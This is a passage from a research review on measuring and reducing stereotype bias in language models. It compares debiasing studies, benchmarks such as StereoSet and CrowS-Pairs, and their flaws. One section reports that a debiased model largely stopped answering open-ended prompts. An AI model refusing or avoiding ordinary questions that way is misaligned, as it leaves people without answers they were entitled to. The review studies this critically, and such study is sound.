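The disagreement is partly about what counts as transfer. Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) treat a moderate correlation, which they define as a statistically significant one between 0.4 and 0.7, as evidence that bias transfers. Steed and colleagues found correlations that would meet this standard in ordinary fine-tuned RoBERTa (0.43 for occupations and 0.59 for toxicity), but they rejected the strong form of the hypothesis because changing the upstream bias had little effect on the downstream bias. Sivakumar and colleagues make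 no claim about causes, and their correlations can't show that a fairer pretrained model would give fairer answers, although they recommend making pretrained models fairer.

Today's chat models are pretrained and then trained to follow instructions. Sivakumar and colleagues compared Mistral and Falcon before and after the instruction training. The pattern of gender bias was almost identical (correlations of 0.98 and 0.99), and its size fell only a little, from 40.9% to 34.1% in Mistral and from 30.9% to 29.5% in Falcon. That training was general, and training aimed at bias may have a larger effect.

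*Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) suggests that fine-tuning can also add biases. Bias here means a strong preference for one answer, which is broader than a stereotype about a social group. The paper compares the pretrained version of Olmo 3 7B with one that had gone through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. The share of prompts that revealed a bias rose from 17.8% before fine-tuning to 35.8% after it. Biases that survived a rewording of the question were more likely to match the answer that the pretrained model preferred, while those that disappeared more often came from fine-tuning. If stereotypes follow the same pattern, asking a question in several forms would help developers tell which ones the model had before fine-tuning.

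## Debiasing chat models with training data and testing them elsewhere

Today's chat models are much larger than BERT, and their developers have already trained them to answer sensitive questions carefully. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest the older limits on transfer mostly still apply. Debiasing these models often carries over to new questions about stereotypes, but with a weaker effect. It makes even less difference to predictions about people's income or employment, and one model became more biased with a small credit dataset.

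How much such a result means depends on how different the test is from the training data. The test may only ask new questions, or it may cover a new domain, such as family life instead of money, or a real decision, such as whom to interview for a job. Apart from two versions of BERT and a few commercial GPT models, the models in these experiments had between 1 and 70 billion parameters. None of the models was among the strongest of late 2026.

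### New questions about the same stereotypes

The biggest improvement came from the easiest test. *Bias Testing and Mitigation in Black Box LLMs using Metamorphic Relations* (Salimian, Uddin and colleagues, 2025) uses BiasAsker, a set of 8,978 questions that invite a stereotyped answer, such as which of two groups is lazier. The researchers reworded some of these questions without changing the meaning, because models that handle the plain version well can fail on a reworded one. GPT-4.1-mini answered "Neither" when asked whether gay or non-binary people are always unable to afford food, but chose non-binary people when the researchers added that the scenario was purely hypothetical.

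Fine-tuning on original and reworded questions raised the share of safe answers from 54.7% to over 88.9%, and the models did no worse on ordinary questions. But the test questions, though new, were in the same domain as the training questions and came from the same three templates, such as "Who do you think is more X, group A or group B?" A model could do well by learning to recognise those templates.

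StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs differ more from each other, since different people wrote them and their questions have different formats. In the master's thesis *Addressing Stereotypes in Large Language Models*, Kazi (2024) trained models on one and tested them on the other. Although the thesis appeared online in November 2025, its main chat model was GPT-3.5, so it provides little evidence about newer models. The training sets had only 20 questions from each of StereoSet's four categories or 8 from each of the nine in CrowS-Pairs. In some versions, Kazi replaced the training questions with paraphrases written by another language model.

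The table shows how often GPT-3.5 chose the stereotyped sentence on StereoSet, which also offers an anti-stereotyped sentence and an unrelated one.

| Category | No training | Trained on CrowS-Pairs | Trained on paraphrased CrowS-Pairs | Trained on StereoSet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 48% | 41% | 51% | 48% |
| Race | 41% | 12% | 21% | 24% |
| Profession | 42% | 28% | 34% | 35% |
| Religion | 37% | 16% | 23% | 26% |

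Training on CrowS-Pairs helped in all four categories, and it helped more than training on StereoSet itself. Paraphrasing the questions weakened the effect every time.

The correction didn't transfer from StereoSet to CrowS-Pairs. After training on StereoSet, GPT-3.5 chose the stereotyped sentence more often in seven of the nine CrowS-Pairs categories. The share rose from 21% to 43% for gender and from 40% to 51% for sexual orientation. It stayed at 36% for race and fell only for religion, from 39% to 36%. Kazi concludes that the fine-tuning is robust, but only the results from training on CrowS-Pairs and testing on StereoSet support this.

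The second result may not be a failure. CrowS-Pairs offers only two sentences per question, and Kazi left out questions that the model didn't answer, so a share of 21% means that GPT-3.5 chose the anti-stereotyped sentence 79% of the time. If the ideal is an even split, as other researchers assume for this test, training on StereoSet brought the model closer to it.

BERT's low scores can also be misread as success. After training on CrowS-Pairs, BERT chose only 5–11% of StereoSet's stereotyped sentences. But untrained BERT scored about as low when Kazi asked it to pick out the stereotype, because it chose the unrelated sentence 74% of the time.

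### From money to other situations

A correction can also transfer to a new domain while the group stays the same. In *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025) corrected gender bias using questions about money and work. One question asks who often has difficulty paying back a loan, with "women" and "men" as possible answers. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Phi-3 Mini to give the two answers equal probability. Their method changes the training objective as well as the data, so it isn't purely data-level debiasing.

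They then tested the models on the gender questions in CrowS-Pairs and BBQ without further training. BBQ consists of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, often with too little information to answer. In one example, a man and a woman were late for a board meeting, and the model is asked which of them was the secretary. Both tests refer to gender in ways the training questions did not, including through names and pronouns.

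The table shows the gap between the probabilities of the stereotyped and anti-stereotyped answers, before and after the correction. Zero means no preference.

| Model | New money questions | CrowS-Pairs | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.560 → 0.059 | 0.616 → 0.427 | 0.360 → 0.225 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.614 → 0.092 | 0.654 → 0.488 | 0.621 → 0.328 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.418 → 0.029 | 0.631 → 0.600 | 0.519 → 0.469 |

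The correction transferred in all three models, but with much less effect. The gap shrank by 85–93% on new money questions, by 10–47% on BBQ and by 5–31% on CrowS-Pairs. Phi had the smallest remaining gap on the money questions but the least transfer, so success on the original kind of question does not reliably predict success on others.

The near-zero gaps on the money questions may also hide some bias. The gaps match the difference between the two average probabilities, so strong preferences in opposite directions on different questions could cancel out.

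### From gender to other groups

Training a model on examples about one group might also reduce its bias about others. *Debias It Yourself* (Raj, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) tested this with training examples based on five exercises that psychologists use to reduce prejudice in people. Each exercise has three steps. In one exercise, the response points out the stereotype, introduces a person who contradicts it, and describes that person in detail. Given the claim that women are too emotional to lead, the response might describe a woman who calmly led a company through a crisis. Llama 3.3 70B wrote the examples, and each training run used 480, about a sixth of which were ordinary instructions.

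In all five exercises, training Llama 3.1 8B only on examples about gender also reduced its bias in other categories. The largest reduction in a category outside the training data was 14.8, which the paper gives as a percentage in one place and as percentage points in another. If the original error were 15 points, roughly Llama's figure on CrowS-Pairs, a 14.8% reduction would leave 12.8 points, while a 14.8-point reduction would leave 0.2. The paper describes these results as reductions relative to the original model, so a percentage seems more likely.

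Raj and colleagues conclude that the model learned a reusable procedure and not only associations about gender. They argue that none of the steps depends on a particular group. A model that had only learned that women can be leaders would not be expected to answer differently about Muslims or old people, but one that had learned to check for unsupported generalisations could apply that check to any group.

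This is plausible, but there are simpler explanations. In some versions of the method, the model answers once and is then told to revise its answer by following the steps. That instruction applies to every group, so it could reduce bias about religion without any training. The next table separates the effects of training and revision in Llama 3.1 8B, using training examples about all nine of the study's categories. WinoGender is a pronoun test similar to WinoBias, scored here by how often the model answers a pair of sentences inconsistently.

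| Method | CrowS-Pairs (ideal 50%) | StereoSet (ideal 50%) | WinoBias gap (points) | WinoGender inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 65.2% | 58.3% | 27.7 | 19.2% |
| Training only | 64.2% | 56.9% | 26.1 | 22.5% |
| Revision only | 45.8% | 45.1% | 12.0 | 15.8% |
| Training and revision | 49.1% | 43.9% | 9.0 | 14.2% |

Most of the improvement came from the revision instruction. Training alone changed little, and it helped the larger models even less. In Qwen3.5 27B, it had no effect clearly beyond chance on any of the bias benchmarks. In Llama 3.3 70B, the only clear change was a slight worsening on StereoSet.

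The trained model didn't visibly follow the procedure either. In 50 open-ended prompts, it never wrote out the steps unless the instructions asked for them. Raj and colleagues see this as a strength of the method, because it means the model did not just copy the format of its training examples. But it leaves little evidence that the model applies a procedure unprompted. They acknowledge that the model may just have become better at producing answers that score well. A stronger test would be to train a second model on the same gender examples, with only the final unbiased statement and not the steps, and check whether less of the effect carried over to other groups.

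Results on open-ended text also call for caution. On the same 50 prompts, training and revision together cut a harm score from 0.96 to 0.10 out of 6, but raised the score for refusing or avoiding the question from 0.10 to 1.94 out of 2, so the model had mostly stopped answering. In a test with 6,000 completions, revision alone hardly changed the share that were negative about a person (10.7% before, 10.3% after). That share fell from 20.9% to 13.1% in sentences about how others regard someone, but rose from 0.5% to 7.5% in sentences about someone's job.

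*No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (Chand, Baca and Ferrara, 2025) found that correcting one kind of bias often makes a model worse in other categories. Two of the four methods it tested subtract a "bias direction" from the model's internal activations while it runs, one edits a few of the model's weights, and one adds an instruction to the prompt. None of them retrains the model on corrected data, so the study is only indirect evidence about data-level debiasing.

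They applied each method to ten models, aiming in turn at gender, race, religion and profession, and then measured all four categories on StereoSet. Their main score combines bias with the ability to tell a meaningful sentence from an unrelated one. With L for the percentage of examples where the model prefers a meaningful sentence and S for the percentage where it prefers the stereotype,

score = L × min(S, 100 − S) / 50

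The score improved significantly in the target category in 20.6% of cases (about 33 of 160). In the other categories, it got significantly worse in 31.5% of tests (about 151 of 480).

The score also falls when a model gets worse at language, so not all of those 151 tests show stronger stereotypes. For example, if L is 90 and S is 60 for gender, the score is 72. If a correction aimed at race lowers L to 80 and leaves S unchanged, the gender score drops to 64. But Chand and colleagues also found many runs in which the preference for stereotypes itself fell in the target category and rose elsewhere. Religion was especially sensitive, but it has only 78 examples, so one changed answer moves S by 1.3 points.

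The methods were also rather weak. Editing the weights reduced the preference for stereotypes in the target category in 72.5% of runs, compared with 45% for the prompt and 35% for the milder form of subtraction. Better methods might do less damage, but Zheng and colleagues saw similar side effects when they filtered and swapped Wikipedia text, so the problem isn't limited to methods that edit the model.

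The two studies may disagree partly because they corrected different things. Chand and colleagues built each correction around one category, for example by comparing the model's activations for "He is" and "She is". Raj and colleagues' exercises are about stereotyping in general, even when the examples are about gender. This explanation is a guess, because neither study tested both kinds of correction on the same model. Raj and colleagues' transfer results also average over several exercises and tests, which could hide cases that got worse.

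### When the stereotype reverses

Training against a stereotype can produce the opposite stereotype. Arzaghi and colleagues saw this when they used an older "unlearning" method with the same questions about money. The average probability of the stereotyped answers fell from 81% to 0% in Gemma and from 71% to 1% in Phi. The models had switched to the opposite answers, such as naming men instead of women as the bad borrowers, which is no fairer.

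The training objective helps explain this. Let s be the probability of the stereotyped answer and a that of the anti-stereotyped one. Leaving out the averages over questions, their own method minimises

λ₁ log s − λ₂ log a + λ₃ (s − a)² + λ₄ D

where D measures how far the model has drifted from its original behaviour on neutral questions, and each λ sets the weight of a term. The older method lacks the third term. The first term keeps falling as s approaches zero, so it rewards the model for going past an even split. The third term is smallest when s and a are equal, so it pulls the model back.

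The extra term is not always necessary. Arzaghi and colleagues also tried training only on the anti-stereotyped answers, which is the closest they came to simple data-level debiasing. This reduced the gap from 0.614 to 0.074 in Gemma, slightly better than the full method, and from 0.418 to 0.122 in Phi, with only a mild reversal. In Llama, it left a larger gap of 0.236. They tested only the full method on other benchmarks and on decisions, so we don't know how well the simpler method transfers.

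Raj and colleagues found more extreme cases among the older methods they used for comparison. One lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on CrowS-Pairs from 65.2% to 9.4%, which left the model more than twice as far from an even split as it began. Their own method also overshot, to 20.9%, when they put a single worked example in the prompt. Even their best combination moved the StereoSet score from 8.3 points above the ideal to 6.1 points below it. All of these would count as successes if judged only by the fall in stereotyped choices.

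### Predicting income, employment and credit

Arzaghi and colleagues fine-tuned their corrected models on three standard datasets to test how the models treat individual people. Adult contains 48,842 census records and is used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The employment data comes from a 2018 survey of 22,835 people in Utah and is used to predict who has a job. German Credit labels 1,000 loan applicants as good or bad risks. The researchers turned each record into text, including the person's sex, and trained the models to predict the outcome.

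The table shows the sum of the absolute TPR gap and the absolute FPR gap between men and women, in percentage points. "Swapped data" means gender-swap augmentation of the task data.

| Dataset and model | No correction | Corrected beforehand | Swapped data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, Llama | 27.5 | 26.5 | 27.5 | 25.5 |
| Employment, Gemma | 25.8 | 24.4 | 25.6 | 24.4 |
| Employment, Phi | 31.8 | 28.8 | 29.7 | 28.0 |
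| Adult, Llama | 30.0 | 28.0 | 29.8 | 28.6 |
| Adult, Gemma | 31.5 | 28.0 | 31.5 | 28.0 |
| Adult, Phi | 39.9 | 36.2 | 30.5 | 29.5 |
| German Credit, Llama | 13.0 | 24.0 | 7.9 | 19.3 |
| German Credit, Gemma | 22.1 | 16.7 | 20.7 | 13.4 |
| German Credit, Phi | 21.4 | 10.9 | 15.7 | 13.0 |

On the two larger datasets, correcting the model beforehand reduced the combined gap every time, but only by 4–11%. The same correction had reduced the gap on money questions by 85–93%. It therefore nearly removed a stereotype from the model's answers about men and women in general, but made only a small difference to its errors about individuals.

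The changes were larger on German Credit but went in both directions. The gap halved in Phi and almost doubled in Llama. The difference in how often Llama gave each gender a positive prediction also rose, from 5.0 to 11.8 points. These results are the least reliable of the three, because the dataset is small and the fine-tuned models were right only 64–68% of the time, compared with 73.8% for logistic regression, a simple statistical model.

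Arzaghi and colleagues report that the overall improvement in this combined gap is statistically significant (p = 0.019). Their test counts how many of the nine comparisons improved (eight did) and ignores the size of each change. The comparisons also share three models and three datasets, so they are not independent.

Correcting the model beforehand did better than swapping gender in the task data in seven of the nine comparisons. Tokpo and colleagues found the opposite with BERT and ALBERT. The results may differ because swapping leaves proxies for gender, such as occupation and working hours, in the census records. Doing both gave a smaller gap than swapping alone in every case except Llama on German Credit.

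In *Self-Debias*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a model on tasks further from its training data. They trained Qwen3-8B on 10,000 BBQ questions with unbiased reasoning written by GPT-4o, then trained it in further rounds to prefer corrected reasoning to biased reasoning. The tests included income and credit prediction, and toxicity detection on Jigsaw's comments.

| Test | Original model | Trained on example answers | After all training |
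|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 95.2 | 96.8 | 97.0 |
| Income (Adult) | 63.1 | 66.5 | 67.1 |
| Credit | 52.2 | 64.2 | 65.8 |
| Toxicity (Jigsaw) | 72.4 | 70.5 | 72.1 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 68.8 | 68.2 | 71.2 |

Training on the example answers, the step closest to ordinary data-level debiasing, produced most of the gains on income and credit but slightly lowered the scores on toxicity and CrowS-Pairs. The improvement on credit is impressive for a model trained on questions about everyday stereotypes. But the comparison reports one score per test and doesn't report the gap between groups, so the model may have become better at predicting credit without becoming fairer.

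Feng and colleagues also give a reason to be careful about telling a model to revise its answer, which had worked well for Raj and colleagues. Asking the original Qwen3-8B to correct itself lowered its credit score from 52.2 to 33.2 and its toxicity score from 72.4 to 20.6. After all the training, the same request made almost no difference to either score. The two studies used different instructions and tests, but a prompt that reduces stereotypes on a benchmark could make a model worse at other tasks.

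Both studies tested models on a new task, but neither had a model choose which job applicants to interview. An employer has no reason to guess whether an applicant earns more than $50,000 or already has a job. German Credit comes closer to a real decision, but it is the smallest dataset and gave the least consistent results. Arzaghi and colleagues also added questions about income and employment to their training data to match the later tasks, which gave their correction an advantage it might not have elsewhere, such as in a hospital.

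They warn that their results may not hold for ranking, recommendation or writing text. A hiring system might rank hundreds of CVs, which often reveal gender through a first name, a women's sports team or a period of maternity leave, whereas the training questions refer to "women" and "men" directly. The partial transfer to BBQ suggests that the correction can work for some less direct references to gender, but an employer would still need to measure the gap on its own applicants.

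## Whether stereotype benchmarks agree about a pretrained model

Researchers often check a pretrained model for stereotypes with StereoSet or CrowS-Pairs, and the two can give opposite results. In Meade and colleagues' comparison of debiasing methods, for instance, swapping racial terms in GPT-2's training text improved its race score on StereoSet but worsened it on CrowS-Pairs. The benchmarks disagree partly because many test items are faulty and partly because they cover different kinds of stereotype. Fixing both problems brings the scores closer, but a good score is still a poor predictor of how biased the model will be in a later task.

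### How the two benchmarks score a model

*StereoSet* (Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, 2020) contains 16,995 test items about gender, profession, race and religion, collected from crowd workers in the United States. For half of them, the worker wrote a sentence with a blank and three words that could fill it. In "The chef made ___ food", for example, "delicious" fits the stereotype of chefs and "disgusting" contradicts it. The third word is always unrelated, like "fish" in "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", and tests the model's language ability. The other half work the same way, except that the model compares follow-on sentences instead of words.

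If a model gives "delicious" a higher probability than "disgusting", the chef item counts as a stereotyped choice. The stereotype score is the percentage of such choices:

stereotype score = 100 × (items where P(stereotype) > P(anti-stereotype)) / (all items)

Nadeem and colleagues calculate this for each group or profession and average the results. The ideal score is 50. They acknowledge that a model can lose points for an accurate association. The chef item is an example, because most chefs do make good food.

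CrowS-Pairs keeps the attribute and changes the group. Nangia, Vania and colleagues (2020), in *CrowS-Pairs*, collected 1,508 pairs of sentences in nine categories, including age, disability and nationality. They explain the scoring with "John ran into his old football friend" and "Shaniqua ran into her old football friend". Simply comparing the probabilities of the two names would mostly measure how common each name is. Instead, they leave the names and pronouns in place, hide each of the shared words in turn, and add up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to the hidden words:

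score(S) = Σ log P(uᵢ | all other words in S)

Here the uᵢ are "ran", "into", "old", "football" and "friend". The sentence with the higher score counts as the model's choice, and the benchmark again reports the percentage of stereotyped choices.

Both benchmarks measure how often a model prefers the stereotype, but not how strongly. A model that slightly favoured the stereotype in every item would score 100, while one that strongly favoured it in half of the items and strongly opposed it in the rest would get the ideal score of 50.

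Scores for small categories are also imprecise. CrowS-Pairs has only 60 pairs about disability, so a model that chose at random would score between about 37% and 63% in 95% of attempts. BERT's score of 61.7% in that category could therefore be due to chance.

In the first comparison between the benchmarks, Nangia and colleagues found similar scores on both, but they had applied their own scoring method to StereoSet's sentences. BERT scored 60.5% on CrowS-Pairs and 60.8% on StereoSet, RoBERTa 64.1% and 60.8%, and ALBERT 67.0% and 68.2%. Using StereoSet's original method on a different portion of the items, Nadeem and colleagues had measured 57.5% for the same version of BERT and 54.4% for the same version of RoBERTa. On StereoSet, RoBERTa therefore looks as biased as BERT by Nangia and colleagues' method but less biased by the original one.

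### Faulty items

*Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) takes its title from a StereoSet item that begins "I really like Norweigan [sic] salmon." The model must then choose between a sentence saying that an exchange student became the star of the art shows and one saying that the student was the star of the football team. StereoSet labels this a test of racial stereotypes, but it is hard to see what either answer could show about race.

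Four of the researchers listed such faults and checked for them in a random sample of 100 items from each part of four benchmarks, except WinoGender, where they checked all 120 items. The table shows the share of items in which they found no faults, and the share in which they found none or only basic ones, such as misspellings or several changes at once.

| Benchmark | No faults | None or only basic faults |
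|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, fill in the blank | 6% | 10% |
| StereoSet, follow-on sentence | 0% | 9% |
| CrowS-Pairs | 3% | 7% |
| WinoBias, grammar | 38% | 48% |
| WinoBias, world knowledge | 22% | 28% |
| WinoGender | 58% | 59% |

Careful proofreading would therefore fix very few items in StereoSet or CrowS-Pairs. Some items, such as a pair about betting on a Scottish or an American horse, have nothing to do with a disadvantaged group. Others have only one sensible answer. In "Vince was poor / rich so he had very little money", a model should favour "poor" because "rich" contradicts the rest of the sentence. In a pair about a construction worker whose wheelbarrow or wheelchair got stuck in the gravel, "wheelbarrow" fits the context better for reasons unrelated to disability.

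StereoSet's design also prevents it from testing some stereotypes. An item that compares "caring" with "mean" as descriptions of a mother can't show whether the model associates "caring" more with mothers than with fathers, which is the more harmful stereotype.

Blodgett and colleagues also question the ideal score of 50%. Neither benchmark's creators explain why an unbiased model should choose the stereotype exactly half the time, and they did not select the items to make that true. Some stereotypes are so demeaning that a good model should give both sentences a very low probability, so it hardly matters which is higher.

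These percentages look much worse than the results of the creators' own checks. Nangia and colleagues had crowd workers judge 100 items from each benchmark, and the workers accepted 80% of those from CrowS-Pairs and 62% of those from StereoSet. But the workers mainly had to decide whether one sentence was more stereotyped than the other. Blodgett and colleagues counted an item as faulty if it had any problem on a long list, though a faulty item may still measure something useful.

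The inventory doesn't show how far the faults change a model's score. If an item contains no real stereotype, the model's choice may be close to a coin toss, which pulls the score towards 50 and makes the model look fairer. Suppose a model chooses the stereotype in 70% of the sound items, but 40% of all items are noise. Its score would be 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 50 = 62. Faults like the wheelbarrow can push the score in either direction, so there is no simple correction.

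### Balancing the kinds of gender stereotype

In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025) repaired the gender items in both benchmarks and measured how much this helped. An expert removed or rewrote faulty items and put the rest into one format, in which the two sentences in each item differ only in gender. This left 223 items from StereoSet and 187 from CrowS-Pairs. They then scored 19 versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT on both sets with the CrowS-Pairs method. Other researchers had already debiased most of these models.

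Before the repairs, the two benchmarks' scores had a rank correlation of 0.325, which was not statistically significant. (A rank correlation of 1 would mean that both ranked the models in the same order.) Repairing the items raised the correlation to 0.447.

The remaining disagreement, they suspected, came from the mix of stereotypes. They sorted the items into four kinds, adapted from research in social psychology:

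| Kind of stereotype | StereoSet | CrowS-Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 22.9% | 7.0% |
| Attitudes and beliefs | 43.5% | 34.8% |
| Roles and behaviours | 22.0% | 53.5% |
| Physical characteristics | 11.7% | about 5% |

A model that connects women with housework but not with timidity would do worse on CrowS-Pairs than on StereoSet. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar therefore weighted the items so that each kind of stereotype made up a quarter of the score, and the correlation between the two benchmarks rose to 0.667.

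This is good evidence that the mix matters, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. With 19 models, a correlation of 0.667 is compatible with a true value from about 0.3 to 0.86, which includes the 0.447 measured before balancing. The models are also variants of a few originals, so they provide less evidence than 19 unrelated models would. In CrowS-Pairs, only about nine items concern physical characteristics, and after balancing, each counts about eleven times as much as an item about roles.

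Differences in the mix of stereotypes can't fully explain the disagreement either, because two benchmarks can rank models quite differently even on the same kind of stereotype. When Zakizadeh and Pilehvar compared the benchmarks on one kind at a time, the correlation was 0.787 for personality traits but only 0.303 for roles and behaviours.

How far the benchmarks agree affects whether someone can tell if a correction worked. The next table shows this with scores for four ordinary models and for versions trained on gender-swapped text.

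| Model | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet | CrowS-Pairs, balanced | StereoSet, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 56.0 → 49.5 | 62.2 → 61.5 | 60.9 → 54.3 | 61.0 → 62.1 |
| BERT-large | 57.6 → 54.4 | 65.0 → 62.2 | 64.5 → 57.6 | 66.0 → 60.6 |
| RoBERTa-base | 60.3 → 48.9 | 69.2 → 54.6 | 70.0 → 50.0 | 66.5 → 53.0 |
| ALBERT-large | 50.3 → 56.0 | 62.2 → 56.6 | 51.7 → 58.3 | 61.0 → 57.2 |

For RoBERTa, both benchmarks show a large improvement. For BERT-base, the bias disappears on CrowS-Pairs but hardly changes on StereoSet. For ALBERT, swapping improved the score on one benchmark and worsened it on the other. Balancing did not remove the discrepancy for BERT-base or ALBERT, although it made the scores of the 19 models more similar overall.

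### Reversing the attribute

The repaired items still compare two groups on a single attribute, and a more recent study found that this comparison can be misleading. Stepanova, Titov and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Minimal Pair*, give an example from Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows the average log-probability per token that the model gives to each description after "Boys" or "Girls". (A token is a word or part of a word, and numbers closer to zero mean a higher probability.)

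| | "are good at math" | "are bad at math" |
|---|---|---|
| Boys | −3.15 | −3.26 |
| Girls | −2.82 | −2.78 |
| Boys minus girls | −0.33 | −0.48 |

The model assigns a higher probability to both descriptions, having mathematical talent and lacking it, after "Girls" than after "Boys". The association with girls is stronger for lacking talent. The first column alone shows only the association between girls and talent.

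To remove this general effect, Stepanova and colleagues subtract the second difference from the first. With x for the average log-probability, G and G′ for the two groups, and A and A′ for the attribute and its opposite:

B = [x(G, A) − x(G′, A)] − [x(G, A′) − x(G′, A′)]

In the example, B = −0.33 − (−0.48) = 0.15. This is positive, so the model leans slightly towards the usual stereotype about boys, the opposite of what the single comparison suggested.

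They applied this to stereotypes in English, Russian, Spanish and Chinese, using nine versions of current open models with roughly 8 to 70 billion parameters. For 17–30% of the stereotypes, the models favoured the same group for both the attribute and its opposite. CrowS-Pairs scoring doesn't check for this, and any test that compares two groups on one attribute has the same weakness. The share of CrowS-Pairs items that give the wrong answer may differ from 17–30%, since these stereotypes came from another dataset and were scored differently.

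Results also depend on how a stereotype is worded. Stepanova and colleagues had language models write paraphrases of each stereotype, such as "Women chatter constantly" for "Women talk a lot", and native speakers accepted over 90% of those they checked. The researchers then split the paraphrases into two random halves and used each half to rank the stereotypes by strength. The two rankings had an average correlation of only 0.62 to 0.68, depending on the measure of strength. Results were most consistent in English and least in Chinese.

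The new measure solves one problem by accounting for the opposite attribute, but this instability remained. If a developer tests only one wording of each stereotype, the result for any single stereotype is not very reliable.

### Ranking the parts of a model

Benchmarks could also disagree because their items depend on different parts of the model. In *Deciphering Stereotypes in Pre-Trained Language Models*, Ma, Scheible and colleagues (2023) looked for the attention heads that matter most. Attention heads are small components that control how much the model's representation of each word draws on the other words. BERT-base has 144 of them in 12 layers.

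The team used BERT, RoBERTa, and two sizes each of T5 and Flan-T5. Their datasets were StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs, WinoBias and ImplicitStereo. They built ImplicitStereo with ChatGPT because the stereotypes in the other three are mostly explicit. In one of its items, someone tells a Muslim who wants to be a chemist, "That's an interesting choice." In the harmless version, the speaker calls chemistry a fascinating career path.

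For each model and dataset, they trained a small classifier on the model's output to recognise stereotyped sentences, leaving the model's own weights unchanged. They then calculated how much each head contributed to the classifier's accuracy, using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result fairly among those who produced it. Imagine switching the heads on one at a time in a random order. With v(S) for the accuracy when only the heads in S are on, the value of head i is

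Sh(i) = average over all orders of [ v(heads before i, and i) − v(heads before i) ]

Suppose a model has two heads, A and B. Accuracy is 50% with neither, 60% with only A, 62% with only B, and 65% with both. A adds 10 points if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, so its value is the average, 6.5. B adds 12 or 5, so its value is 8.5. The two values sum to 15, the total improvement. With 144 heads there are too many orders to try them all, so Ma and colleagues used 250 random ones.

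About 15–30% of the attention heads accounted for most of the effect. But the head rankings from different datasets correlated only weakly (0.10 to 0.42), even within one model. On that evidence alone, the four datasets might be measuring largely different things.

In the next experiment, however, a ranking of attention heads from one dataset was still useful for another. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to recognise the stereotypes in one dataset, then removed heads according to their ranking on a different dataset. Accuracy stayed fairly stable when they removed the lowest-ranked heads and fell noticeably when they removed the highest-ranked ones.

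The two results are compatible if many heads do similar jobs. Most of the 144 heads contribute very little, so their order is close to arbitrary, yet they strongly affect the correlation. The rankings from two datasets can therefore differ for most heads and still have roughly the same important heads at the top.

Ma and colleagues suggest that the rankings differ because of how they sampled the heads. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because when they repeated the calculation with new random numbers, they got almost the same ranking (a correlation of 0.96 or 0.97). But when they trained BERT's weights together with the classifier instead of leaving them fixed, the new rankings correlated with the earlier ones at only 0.35 to 0.69. So a ranking depends heavily on the method as well as on the dataset.

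They also tried to debias the models by removing the attention heads that contributed most to recognising stereotypes, as ranked using ImplicitStereo. This improved every model's combined score for stereotypes and language ability. In T5-base, removing 62 heads brought the stereotype score to within 0.11 of the ideal 50. The losses in task performance were mostly small, although RoBERTa's accuracy on one textual inference task fell from 72.6% to 67.2%.

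When Ma and colleagues used BERT's ranking to remove heads from RoBERTa, and RoBERTa's to remove heads from BERT, the combined score improved less consistently than with each model's own ranking. Both models still beat their original scores at the best point, which was 29 heads removed for BERT and 37 for RoBERTa. BERT's ranking worked much better on three other copies of BERT that differed only in the random numbers used in pretraining.

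### Does every model need its own test?

Ma and colleagues conclude that stereotypes differ between models, and that developers therefore need "model-specific stereotype assessment datasets and tailored debiasing techniques". Their evidence supports the need for tailored debiasing better than the need for model-specific datasets.

Tailoring debiasing to each model makes sense for this method at least, because removing heads requires knowing what each head does in that model. BERT and RoBERTa were trained on different text with different objectives, so there is no reason to expect the fifth head in layer nine to do the same thing in both. But two models could store the same stereotypes in different places, and the same test sentences would then work for both.

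The argument for separate test data rests mainly on Ma and colleagues' lists of the words that received the most attention from the five most important heads in each model. For stereotypes about African people, BERT's list included "violent" and "pirates" and RoBERTa's did not. For stereotypes about older people, "bankrupt" ranked much higher in RoBERTa's list than in BERT's. The lists also overlapped a lot. For example, both included "terrorist" and "threats" for Muslims.

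These lists show which words help a classifier recognise a stereotype, not which stereotypes the model itself is biased towards. To recognise a sentence that stereotypes Muslims as violent, a model must have learned that the stereotype exists, whether or not it has that bias itself. The success of removing heads suggests that recognising stereotypes and being biased towards them are related, but it doesn't show that the attended words reflect the model's own biases.

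The heads may also respond partly to unpleasant language in general. Ma and colleagues rewrote 50 stereotyped sentences to keep the stereotype but express the opposite feeling. Classifiers trained on StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs or WinoBias changed their predictions in 66–92% of cases. Because of this serious weakness in the three public datasets, the team relied on ImplicitStereo for the word lists and the debiasing.

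If one dataset misses some of a model's stereotypes, developers can use a wider range of datasets and add items for stereotypes found in a particular model. This more modest recommendation fits the evidence better than giving each model only its own test, which would make it impossible to compare different models, or a model with its debiased version if the two had different tests.

### From a benchmark score to a later task

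Even if all the benchmarks agreed, their scores would measure only intrinsic bias. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested whether such scores predict bias in a task. They used SEAT's forerunner, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), rather than StereoSet or CrowS-Pairs. WEAT makes the same kind of comparison as SEAT, but with the vectors of single words.

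They began with two common types of word embeddings, word2vec and fastText, and made each more or less biased in two ways. The first method removed up to 5% of the training text, deleting stereotyped sentences such as "She was a talented housekeeper" to reduce bias, or sentences that went against the stereotype to increase it. The second method moved the word vectors closer together or further apart after training.

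After each change, they measured WEAT again and trained a new system on the altered embeddings, either to resolve pronouns in English or to detect hate speech in English or Spanish. They then compared each system's errors between groups, for instance how often it missed the right answer when a sentence contradicted the stereotype.

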